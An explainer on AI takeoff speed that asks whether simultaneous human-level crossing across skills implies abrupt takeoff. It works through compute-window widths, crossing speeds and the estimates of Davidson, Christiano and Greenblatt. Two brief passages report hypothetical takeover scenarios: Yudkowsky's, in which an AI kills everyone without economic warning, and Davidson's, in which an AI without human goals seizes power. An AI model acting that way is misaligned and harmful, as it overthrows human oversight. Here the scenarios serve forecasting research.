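# If AI reaches human level in many skills at once, must takeoff be abrupt when compute grows smoothly?

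## Why would reaching human level in many skills at once suggest an abrupt takeoff?

"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from useful but limited to transformative. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes takeoff from "timelines", which are guesses at when transformative AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI's abilities and effects grow, whether gradually over years or explosively over days or weeks.

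In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on a blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, describes Hanson as expecting something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades with no single moment at which it happened, and Yudkowsky as expecting takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their developers intend, later argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated at length online. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate takeoff speed. Its median estimate was about three years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it.

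One argument for an abrupt takeoff is that a single training process now improves a model at law, chemistry and programming together, so AI might pass human level in most mental work at about the same time.

### How one training run raises many skills

Developers of large language models begin with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make the right answers more likely. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and work through problems, but much of its breadth comes from pretraining.

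A language model learns many skills at once because it has to predict many kinds of text, including chemistry lectures, court rulings, French novels and computer programs. Guessing the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, and guessing how a French sentence ends takes some French. Training reduces the loss, which is the model's average error over the whole mixture, so nobody has to pick out a skill to improve. By contrast, a thousand times more computing makes a chess engine better only at chess.

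Loss also falls regularly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the pattern as a power law, in which each doubling of a key input brings the same fractional improvement. They also report scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. An average like that can hide large differences between subjects, and Sarma and colleagues caution that the link from loss and exam scores to general intelligence is unclear.

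Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP ("floating-point operations"). Davidson mentions that developers had already completed a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the time he wrote. Numbers this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and four OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

Developers also find better algorithms, which get more out of the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. A developer who used the same number of operations in both years would therefore gain one OOM of effective compute.

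### The argument in four steps

With those terms, the argument goes like this:

1. More effective compute raises most cognitive skills together.
2. The amounts of effective compute at which those skills reach human level lie close together.
3. So most cognitive work becomes automatable within a narrow range of effective compute.
4. So the change is abrupt.

The range in step 3 is the compute window, which runs from the compute AI needs to match humans at a modest share of cognitive tasks to the compute it needs to match them at nearly all. Simultaneous crossing means reaching human level in most skills inside a narrow window. Davidson starts the window at 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess is that it spans four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

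Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, so it needs separate support. Two skills can improve at the same rate and still reach human level far apart if people are poor at one and very good at the other. For example, a model might improve equally fast at spelling and at running a laboratory, but pass most people at spelling many OOMs earlier.

Step 3 also requires computing power as well as skill. Davidson distinguishes tasks that AI can "readily perform" from tasks that it can "readily automate". AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from reorganising their work around it and could do so within a year of making it a priority. AI can readily automate the task if the world also has enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does that task now. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough chips to run one copy,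 it would automate almost nothing.

The dispute is over step 4. Step 3 gives a width in OOMs, but "abrupt" could refer to calendar time, to how surprised people are, or to how suddenly the rest of the world changes. Inferring any of these from the width requires further assumptions.

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He wrote in the 2021 exchange that there are ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once", but he meant a general core of intelligence, of the kind he thinks separates humans from chimpanzees. He called the breadth of GPT-3, the best-known pretrained model of the time, "weirdly shallow". So the four-step argument doesn't depend on his view of intelligence, and he could still expect an abrupt takeoff even if pretraining played no part in it.

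### Two replies to the last step

Even if many skills reach human level within the same window of compute, crossing that window takes time. If the window is four OOMs wide and the largest training runs gain one OOM of effective compute a year, crossing it takes four years, however closely the skills cluster inside it. A developer could skip the middle only by multiplying effective compute by 10,000 at once. Someone who accepts this reply can defend step 4 only by showing that the window is very narrow or that developers will cross it very quickly.

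Christiano replies that before anybody has an incredibly intelligent AI, "we will probably have a slightly worse AI", which would already transform the world nearly as much. On this view, weaker systems will have been changing the economy for some time before AI matches people at everything. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't follow, because a precursor can contain most of the technology and have hardly any of the effect.

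These replies are independent. Developers could take a decade to cross the window, with almost nobody finding a profitable use for AI until the far end. Or they could cross it in six months, after ten years in which systems below the window had already had large effects. Christiano's reply is somewhat in tension with simultaneous crossing, though. The closer together the human-level points are, the fewer tasks AI does at human level just before the window, and the less a weaker system has to offer. Its value would have to come from work where a worse-than-human result is good enough because it's cheap, quick or checked by a person.

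### Continuous, slow and expected

People arguing about step 4 tend to conflate the claims that takeoff will be continuous, that it will be slow, and that people will see it coming. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Scott Alexander compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. He was thinking of Davidson's forecast, in which AI improves without any sudden break and takes over most of the world's cognitive work in about three years.

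Image generation went much the same way in the 2010s. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) uses the example of GANs, an early type of image-generating model. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more compute, and no single project leapt ahead. A discontinuity is a gain in one step that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. The history of GANs has none by that standard, although the whole change took only about four years.

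Whether people expect the change is also a separate question. *continuous takeoff is a bad name* illustrates this with curves. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but someone who has seen only its flat beginning can't tell when it will turn upward or where it will level off. A staircase is made of jumps, but after a few steps anyone can predict the next one. The essay suggests the terms "regular" and "irregular" progress instead. These terms would help, because *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have extrapolated from the past, which makes predictability part of the definition.

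Even steady growth can surprise people who are watching the wrong thing. Alexander explains Yudkowsky's view with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Someone later works out the right measure and finds that the growth rate was constant throughout.

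Slow change isn't necessarily easier to notice than a jump. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* (2020) suggests that people may get used to gradual advances and fail to see how far AI has got, whereas a jump could alert them, though possibly too late.

Many writers use "slow takeoff" to mean a continuous one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the blogger Raemon complains that newcomers mistake this for a claim about calendar time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would already be helping to develop better AI along the way. It is clearer to use "fast takeoff" only for a takeoff that takes little calendar time, with or without a jump.

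### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output so that people could check it against data. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even a takeoff that counts as slow on this test would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

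Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubled in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, the doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every later ratio has been below 2. For AI, he guesses that there will be a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settle slightly below 2, and he gives a better than one-in-five chance of a ratio above 8.

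Smooth growth can fail the test for a slow takeoff, which is that output completes a doubling over four years before its first one-year doubling begins. Christiano gave a simple example in the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%, which takes the total from twice human output to four times. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from about 1% of human output to 100%, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

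If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output has grown by perhaps a quarter in the preceding four years, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output has grown at the same exponential rate throughout.

When Christiano wrote the 2018 essay, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by this test. In the later discussion he raised that to 40–50%, with almost all of the probability on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and less than 10% on something like a sudden leap.

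Yudkowsky expects no four-year doubling of economic output. In his main scenario, growth "stays at 5%/year" until an AI kills everyone, so economic statistics would give no warning. He is willing to call what happens after that a one-year doubling if it includes the AI consuming the solar system.

### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

World output measures AI's effect on the economy, while the compute window concerns what AI can do. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses "capabilities takeoff" for the rise in what AI can do as it approaches and passes human level, and "impact takeoff" for the rise in AI's effect on the world, from significant to something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

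A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most of the economy, and if those barriers were lifted over several decades, the impact would be slow. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities if businesses adopt more advanced systems with less delay. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until an AI that doesn't share human goals seizes power, and then the entire impact arrives at once.

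In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might therefore raise output by far less than tenfold. He also warns that economic statistics lag, so they may show little until long after developers have built something dangerous.

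Steps 1 to 3 of the argument are about capabilities. Concluding from them that the economy will change overnight requires a further assumption about how quickly people will put AI to use. Davidson thinks AI's impact is probably more important than its capabilities, but harder to forecast because more things influence it. His three-year median is therefore for what AI could readily automate, and doesn't account for delays in deploying it.

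## How does a range of compute turn into a length of time?

The time needed to cross the compute window is its width divided by the crossing speed, which is how many OOMs of effective compute the largest training run gains each year:

years to cross = window (OOMs) ÷ crossing speed (OOMs per year)

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) bases his forecast on this relation, using the average speed across the whole range of compute. The average matters because the speed can change partway through, as it does in his model.

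### Three sources of speed

The effective compute of a training run is the number of dollars spent on computing, times the operations each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that in one year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then rises sixfold. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so in OOMs the three gains are about 0.30, 0.18 and 0.30, for a total of 0.78.

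In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson considers an example in which, with 2020 algorithms, a weaker AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and a stronger one takes 10³⁶, a gap of six orders of magnitude. He supposes that spending grows at 30% a year, operations per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These rates add up to 110% a year, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

The percentages are continuously compounded rates, like interest that a bank adds at every instant, so 40% means a rise of 49% over a full year. Unlike ordinary annual percentages, these rates can be added together. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to OOMs per year, so a rate of 110% is about 0.48.

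A slide deck on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives a similar breakdown for the preceding decade: about 0.5 OOMs a year from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms, for a total of 1 OOM a year. Because these rates add, losing one slows the crossing but doesn't stop it. Without algorithmic progress, the total would have been 0.6 OOMs a year, and crossing four OOMs would have taken almost seven years instead of four.

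But errors in width and speed multiply. The slides pair a narrow window of one OOM with a speed of 2 OOMs a year, which gives half a year. They pair a wide window of eight OOMs with a speed of 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 16 years. The widths differ by a factor of eight and the speeds by a factor of four, so the times differ by a factor of 32.

### Waiting times for different windows

Davidson estimates that effective compute grows by an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year, or roughly triples, before counting any help from AI. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2025) later estimated that a year of AI progress amounts to around 15 times more effective compute. That is about 1.2 OOMs, more than twice Davidson's figure.

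| Window | Growth in effective compute | Time at 0.5 OOMs a year | Time at 1.2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 10 times | 2 years | 10 months |
| 2 OOMs | 100 times | 4 years | 1 year 8 months |
| 4 OOMs | 10,000 times | 8 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 OOMs | 100 million times | 16 years | 6.7 years |

The two speeds apply to different periods. Davidson was forecasting a future period in which investment has surged and then run into limits, while Greenblatt was describing the pace of progress at the time of writing.

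Even at the higher speed, a takeoff lasting days would need a very narrow window. At 1.2 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by about 5% in a week, so that 5% would have to take AI from a modest share of cognitive work to nearly all of it. A takeoff of a year or two fits these numbers much more easily, since it needs a window of only one or two OOMs.

### Why narrow windows go by faster in Davidson's toy model

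Davidson's figure of 0.5 comes from a toy model that leaves out AI's own contribution to research. The model begins after what he calls "wake up", when companies and governments grasp how much advanced AI could be worth and raise their investment as fast as they can. He splits spending on the largest training run into the world's total spending on chips and the share of those chips that the run uses. In the *Takeoff speeds report* his central guesses are roughly these:

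| Source of growth after "wake up" | Continuous rate per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 75% | 0.33 |
| Operations per dollar, at first | 23% | 0.10 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% | 0.13 |
| Total | 151% | 0.66 |

Davidson calls the numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and the evidence for them is thin. For the growth of chip spending, he looked at the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions production during the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He got a range from each and averaged the midpoints. For algorithms, he took the rate at which researchers had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test. He roughly halved that rate because progress is easier on a test that gives quick feedback than on a system nobody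 has built before.

The largest item in the table is the only one close to a limit, since no training run can use more than all of the world's chips. Davidson thinks a run could realistically use at most about 10% of what those chips can compute in a year, which a developer could reach by using 30% of them for four months. When he wrote, the largest run was three to four OOMs below that maximum. He expected the gap to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030, because the budget of the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's supply of computing grew only about fivefold.

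The toy model allows the share to grow by one OOM. At 0.33 OOMs a year, that takes three years, during which the total speed is about 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the share stops growing, the remaining sources give about 0.33 OOMs a year. Davidson puts the later speed at about 0.4 OOMs a year, and he expects chips to improve faster as research spending builds up.

On Davidson's estimate, developers cross a window of two OOMs in only two to three years, because it fits almost entirely inside the fast phase, when they cover 0.7 OOMs a year. A window of four OOMs takes about eight years. Developers cover the first two OOMs or so in three years, then need almost five more to cover the rest at 0.4 OOMs a year. The average falls to 0.5 OOMs a year only over this longer window.

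On Davidson's assumptions, the 0.5 column in the earlier table is therefore too slow for narrow windows. One OOM takes about 17 months at his initial speed, not two years. Eight OOMs take nearly 18 years, because developers cross most of that window after the share has reached its ceiling.

This advantage depends on when the window opens. If developers have already pushed the share to its maximum by then, two OOMs take five years at 0.4 OOMs per year. Davidson points out that, oddly, building enormous training runs early, before AI is very capable, would rule out the fastest crossings. He doesn't recommend it on that basis, because early scaling might also bring on the "wake up" and leave less time to prepare.

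At the other extreme, he imagines one company buying most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and using it to make the largest run a hundred times bigger. If the window were two OOMs or narrower, that purchase alone could take AI across it. He thinks an increase of two OOMs in a year is conceivable, though his central guess for growth in the share is far lower.

The crossing takes longer under other assumptions. Davidson's best guess rises from eight years to about 12 when he models human investment in more detail, with extra bottlenecks and still no help from AI. He also applies the growth rates from an earlier forecast in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed for advanced AI from comparisons with biology. Those rates are 0.36 OOMs a year at first and 0.26 later, so the same four OOMs would take 11 years at the first rate and 15 at the second.

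### How crowded the thresholds are

Dividing width by speed gives the length of the whole crossing, but not when most of the change happens. Davidson uses a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks such as arithmetic, chess and science lie at different points of a landscape and rising water represents improving AI. Davidson suggests imagining each task's area as proportional to its economic value. If the water rises steadily, the area it covers each year depends on how much land lies at the height it has reached. It covers little new land each year as it climbs a steep mountainside, but it floods a plateau almost all at once.

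The same idea can be written as a formula. Let x be the current level of effective compute in OOMs. Let F(x) be the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by value, whose human-level point lies at or below x. The density f(x) is the share of tasks per OOM around that level. Then

yearly rise in F = f(x) × crossing speed

or, in calculus notation, dF/dt = f(x) · dx/dt. The units confirm it: share per OOM times OOMs per year is share per year. If 10% of tasks have their thresholds in the next OOM and developers cover half an OOM a year, AI reaches human level at another 5% of tasks each year.

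To see the effect of the density, suppose an economy has ten cognitive tasks of equal value, and effective compute grows by exactly one OOM a year. In the scattered case, AI reaches human level at one more task after each OOM. In the clustered case, it reaches human level at one task after two OOMs, at eight between 5.1 and 5.8 OOMs, and at the last after nine.

| End of year | Tasks at human level, scattered | Tasks at human level, clustered |
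|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Compute grows identically in both cases, but the scattered thresholds produce a gradual rise of ten percentage points a year, while the clustered ones produce no rise for three years and then 80 points in a single year. Simultaneous crossing matters because it means that many thresholds lie within a small range of compute, and the speed of the rise depends on that density multiplied by how fast developers increase compute.

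The cluster's eight thresholds span 0.7 OOMs, which take about eight months to cross if compute grows by one OOM a year, 17 months at 0.5 OOMs a year and seven months at 1.2. You can't tell from a graph of F against time alone whether a steep rise came from closely spaced thresholds or fast compute growth, because a density of 80% per OOM at half an OOM a year gives the same slope as 40% per OOM at one OOM a year.

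The example also shows that a single width can make the change look more gradual than it would be for most of the economy, because the window includes the last task. Davidson measures the window from 20% of tasks to 100%, which in the clustered case runs from 5.1 OOMs to nine. That width of 3.9 OOMs is almost exactly his best guess for the real economy. Someone who knew only the width might expect a steady change over about four years, but AI would go from 20% to 90% of tasks in eight months and then take more than three years to manage the last one.

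Widely separated thresholds have the opposite effect, especially if compute grows slowly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy with one cognitive task and one physical task, whose threshold is seven OOMs higher. The world's computing capacity grows by about 22% a year, or 0.09 OOMs, so the cognitive task becomes automatable after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. At 1.2 OOMs a year, the 80-year wait between them would shrink to about six years. The thresholds are assumptions, and they are for the compute needed to run AI, not to train it, but the arithmetic is the same.

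The formula also treats each task as having a single point at which AI becomes good enough, but real performance improves gradually. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. When performance rises this gradually, the point at which AI counts as human-level depends on how many failures an employer will tolerate. An employer who insists on 99% success would put a task's threshold at a higher level of compute than one who accepts 70%.

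### The curves that economists assume

Economic models of automation need some version of F, but nobody has measured one for the whole economy. Modellers therefore have to choose its shape, and that choice determines much of how sudden automation looks in their results.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses about the simplest shape possible in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. The automated share stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches the start of the window. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute until every task is automatable, and stays at 100% from there. Inside the window, the formula is

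F = F₀ + (1 − F₀) × (OOMs crossed so far ÷ width of the window)

where F₀ is the initial share. The density is therefore the same at every point in the window. If 5% of tasks start out automated and the window is four OOMs wide, each OOM adds about 24 percentage points. That is 12 points a year at 0.5 OOMs a year, or 28 at 1.2.

Epoch AI sets F₀ so that the model reproduces the share of world output that now goes to computing. Users choose the width from a wide range of values. Epoch AI chose the straight line because it is easy to work with, and states that the model could use any other curve. The gradual rise inside the window is therefore an assumption of *GATE*, not a finding. The straight line spreads the thresholds evenly, which rules out a cluster like the one in the ten-task example unless the user makes the entire window narrow. It also creates a sharp corner at the start of the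 window, where automation jumps from no growth to its full rate of growth.

*GATE* also counts some of the benefit of letting a trained model compute for longer on each task, so its horizontal axis doesn't measure training compute alone. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out the quantity and quality of data. If a task requires data that no amount of compute can replace, the task has no threshold on that axis, and dividing OOMs by speed gives no date for it.

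In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) start from the distribution of thresholds instead. They divide work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, and they prefer to interpret complexity as the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. An "automation index" marks the most complex task that machines can do, and the automated share is the fraction of tasks below it. The index grows exponentially at a constant rate, so it gains the same number of OOMs every year. The density formula applies here too, except that the thresholds mostly concern the computing needed to perform a task.

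They then try several distributions, which lead to very different transitions:

- In the "business-as-usual" scenario, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail of ever harder tasks. The unautomated share shrinks by a constant percentage each year, which they set at 1%, and never reaches zero.
- In the two scenarios that end in AI able to do everything, complexity has a maximum. The automated share rises in a straight line against log compute, as it does inside *GATE*'s window, and reaches 100% after 20 years in one scenario and five in the other.
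- In the "bout of automation" scenario, they mix the two shapes, so that machines quickly take over a large block of tasks and a long tail remains.

The 20-year and five-year timelines are inputs to Korinek and Suh's model. They come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AI might match people at everything within five to 20 years. Korinek and Suh set the maximum complexity so that automation would finish on schedule. This reverses Davidson's calculation, because they start with a time and a growth rate and derive the width. At 0.5 OOMs a year, the 20-year scenario would leave ten OOMs to go, and the five-year scenario would leave 2.5.

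With a Pareto tail, the length of the crossing depends heavily on the chosen endpoint. Each tenfold cut in the unautomated share takes the same number of orders of magnitude of compute. Going from 20% to 90% automated cuts the unautomated share from 80% to 10%, a factor of eight. Going from 90% to 99% cuts it by a factor of ten, so those nine percentage points take slightly longer than the previous 70. A crossing that ends at 100% never finishes. Two people who agree about this distribution could therefore disagree about whether takeoff is fast if one measures to 90% and the other to 99%.

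*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also assumes a Pareto tail, in a model of how much AI research AI can do. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, instead of by compute. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, an evaluation organisation, has found that this length doubles every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. Combining that trend with the distribution of human completion times gives the speed of automation, so both factors in the formula now rest partly on data. The tail is still an assumption, and it determines how long the hardest research tasks remain unautomated.

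## How wide is the compute window?

Nobody has measured the compute window, so estimates of its width rely on indirect evidence and range from about one to about ten orders of magnitude. The best-known estimate comes from Davidson, who uses the term "effective FLOP gap" for the increase in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as automated driving might account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

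### Davidson's evidence for four orders of magnitude

Davidson's best guess of four OOMs is a compromise between kinds of evidence that suggest quite different widths:

| Evidence | Width it suggests |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 compared with GPT-3, and the spread across benchmarks | About 5 OOMs |
| Brain size in humans and animals | About 2 OOMs |
| Length of tasks | More than 5 OOMs |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Narrower than otherwise |
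| Compute needed for full automation | Less than about 9 OOMs |

GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Davidson guesses that two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which would require five OOMs. He bases this on his impression of how much better GPT-3 was. He also looked at extrapolated scores on language benchmarks, which suggested that models would master some benchmarks about four OOMs before others. He expects the gap for jobs to be wider, because jobs vary more than language benchmarks do.

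The figure for task length comes from a theory that training takes far more compute when each example requires a month of thought than when it requires a few seconds. A month is about five OOMs longer than ten seconds. So if short examples are enough for 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks need long ones, the window is more than five OOMs wide.

The difficulty of automating part of a job, by contrast, narrows the window, because Davidson counts a task only if organisations could soon reorganise their work around AI. If a firm can't hand over a fifth of an accountant's work without redesigning the whole job, AI doesn't reach the 20% mark until it can do nearly everything an accountant does. The window then starts later and is narrower, even though the skills themselves are no closer together.

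Finally, the window can't be wider than the compute gap between existing AI and AI that can do everything. Davidson's median guess is that full automation would take a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest run when he wrote was 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11.5 OOMs smaller (his summary gives 7.5, apparently a slip). He also judges that AI from a run 300 times bigger than that, about 10²⁷ FLOP, could do less than 20% of tasks. On that view, the window lies between 10²⁷ and 10³⁶ FLOP, so it is narrower than nine OOMs.

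This ceiling is only as reliable as the figure of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation. *GATE* cites an estimate by Ajeya Cotra that a person's brain performs around 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, which is 12 OOMs less. If full automation took 10³¹ FLOP, the ceiling would drop to four OOMs. In a shorter post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson writes that a median of 10³¹ would raise his probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from about 50% to about 70%. The window can't be wide if full automation takes little compute. His simulation accounts for this, which lowers its median window to 3.3 OOMs.

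The upper limit on the window's width also falls as developers scale up, because each OOM they gain while AI can't readily perform 20% of tasks lies outside the window. At Greenblatt's pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, the largest runs would have gained about four OOMs between mid-2023 and late 2026, reaching more than 10²⁸ FLOP. If AI still can't readily perform 20% of tasks at that level, and 10³⁶ is right, the window is narrower than eight OOMs. If AI has already passed 20%, it did so well before the 10³² FLOP that Davidson's model assumes, so either the window is wider than he thought or full automation needs less compute than he thought.

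### Why brain size gives the narrowest window

On average, people with bigger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests. Davidson takes the data to mean that a 10% bigger brain adds about five IQ points. Making a brain ten times bigger takes about 24 such increases, so he gets a gain of roughly 120 points. He thinks this is enough to cross the window, though he admits he is "extrapolating heroically".

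The width then depends on what a bigger brain corresponds to in AI. Developers who make a model ten times bigger usually train it on about ten times more data too, so training compute rises a hundredfold. If a brain ten times bigger corresponds to that, the window is two OOMs. If it only does ten times more computing over the same lifetime, the window is one OOM. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report favours the smaller number and knows of no evidence that people with bigger brains learn from more data than other people. Across species, though, animals with more cortical neurons do take longer to develop. Cats take about two weeks to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, and humans take about eight months.

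IQ gives a narrow window because it reflects a general ability that people apply to almost everything. Adding 120 points to a person's IQ would improve their law, chemistry and programming together. But Davidson points out that an AI that is limited in most ways may still have a large advantage over people at some tasks, so it can automate many of them long before it has anything like general human ability. An estimate based on brain size leaves this out, so it puts the start of the window too late.

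The reviewer suggests a chart of all cognitive work, with the minimum IQ a person needs for a task on the horizontal axis and the task's difficulty for machines on the vertical axis. From brain size we can estimate at most how far AI has to move horizontally. Automation has to get from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, which takes longer than the horizontal movement alone.

For this reason the reviewer treats the figure from brain size as a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, and objects to Davidson averaging it with the others. If one kind of evidence shows that the window is at least two OOMs wide and another shows that it is at least five, then it is at least five, and averaging the two makes no sense. Brain size is Davidson's main reason for doubting that the window is much wider than five OOMs, but it can't rule out greater widths if it gives only a lower bound.

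Some people argue more directly for a narrow window, because human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other species. If tiny physical differences separate a mediocre thinker from a genius, the same step might be easy for AI developers too. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, an organisation that collects historical evidence on AI progress, disputes this inference. Harmful mutations enter the human gene pool in every generation, so people would vary in ability even if brains were very hard to improve. A small mutation can make a brain work worse, just as removing a random part can make an engine run worse, but this is little evidence about how hard it is to build a better one.

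### How much ability does ten times more compute buy?

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt compares compute with human ability without counting tasks, by considering how many standard deviations (SDs) of human ability a model gains from each OOM of effective compute. On a normal distribution, someone one SD above the median does better than 84% of people, and someone two SDs above does better than 98%. In a profession of two million people, the best person is almost five SDs above the median.

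Greenblatt's best guess, based on four kinds of evidence, is 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars". He assumes that developers also use part of each OOM to run three times as many copies of the model at 1.25 times the speed.

The first is exams. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Greenblatt converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into SDs and subtracted. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, a test for American college applicants, by 1.2 on the law school admission test and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. On the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, the gains were 1.0 for the quantitative part and 1.4 for the verbal part. The five gains average 1.2 SDs, or 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

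OpenAI's "o-series" models support a similar estimate. From o1-preview to o1 to o3, each model did about one SD better than the last on programming contests and on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about the same size. This compute went into reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise on problems and learn from whether they succeed. The gains are therefore evidence of how more practice at mathematics and programming improves those two skills, but they are little guide to how widely pretraining improves others.

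Brain size gives a much higher figure. A brain one SD above average is about 12% bigger and goes with about 0.3 SDs of extra IQ. Making a brain ten times bigger takes 20 such steps, or six SDs of IQ. Greenblatt lowers this to three SDs if a bigger brain is like a bigger model with more data, and gives an overall range of two to six. The correlation may also exaggerate the effect of size, because ageing shrinks brains and lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same.

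The last figure comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player at hour 15 to slightly above the best at hour 40. That is about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or around four SDs per OOM. Greenblatt estimates two to four, because progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. He suspects the figure would be closer to one if the program couldn't search possible moves while playing.

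Dividing five SDs by each rate gives the compute needed to go from the median to the best person in a field of two million:

| Basis for the rate | SDs per OOM | Compute for 5 SDs | Time at 0.5 OOMs a year | Time at 1.2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests | About 1 | 5 OOMs | 10 years | 4.2 years |
| Greenblatt's best guess | 1.2 | 4.2 OOMs | 8.3 years | 3.5 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, lower figure | 2 | 2.5 OOMs | 5 years | 2.1 years |
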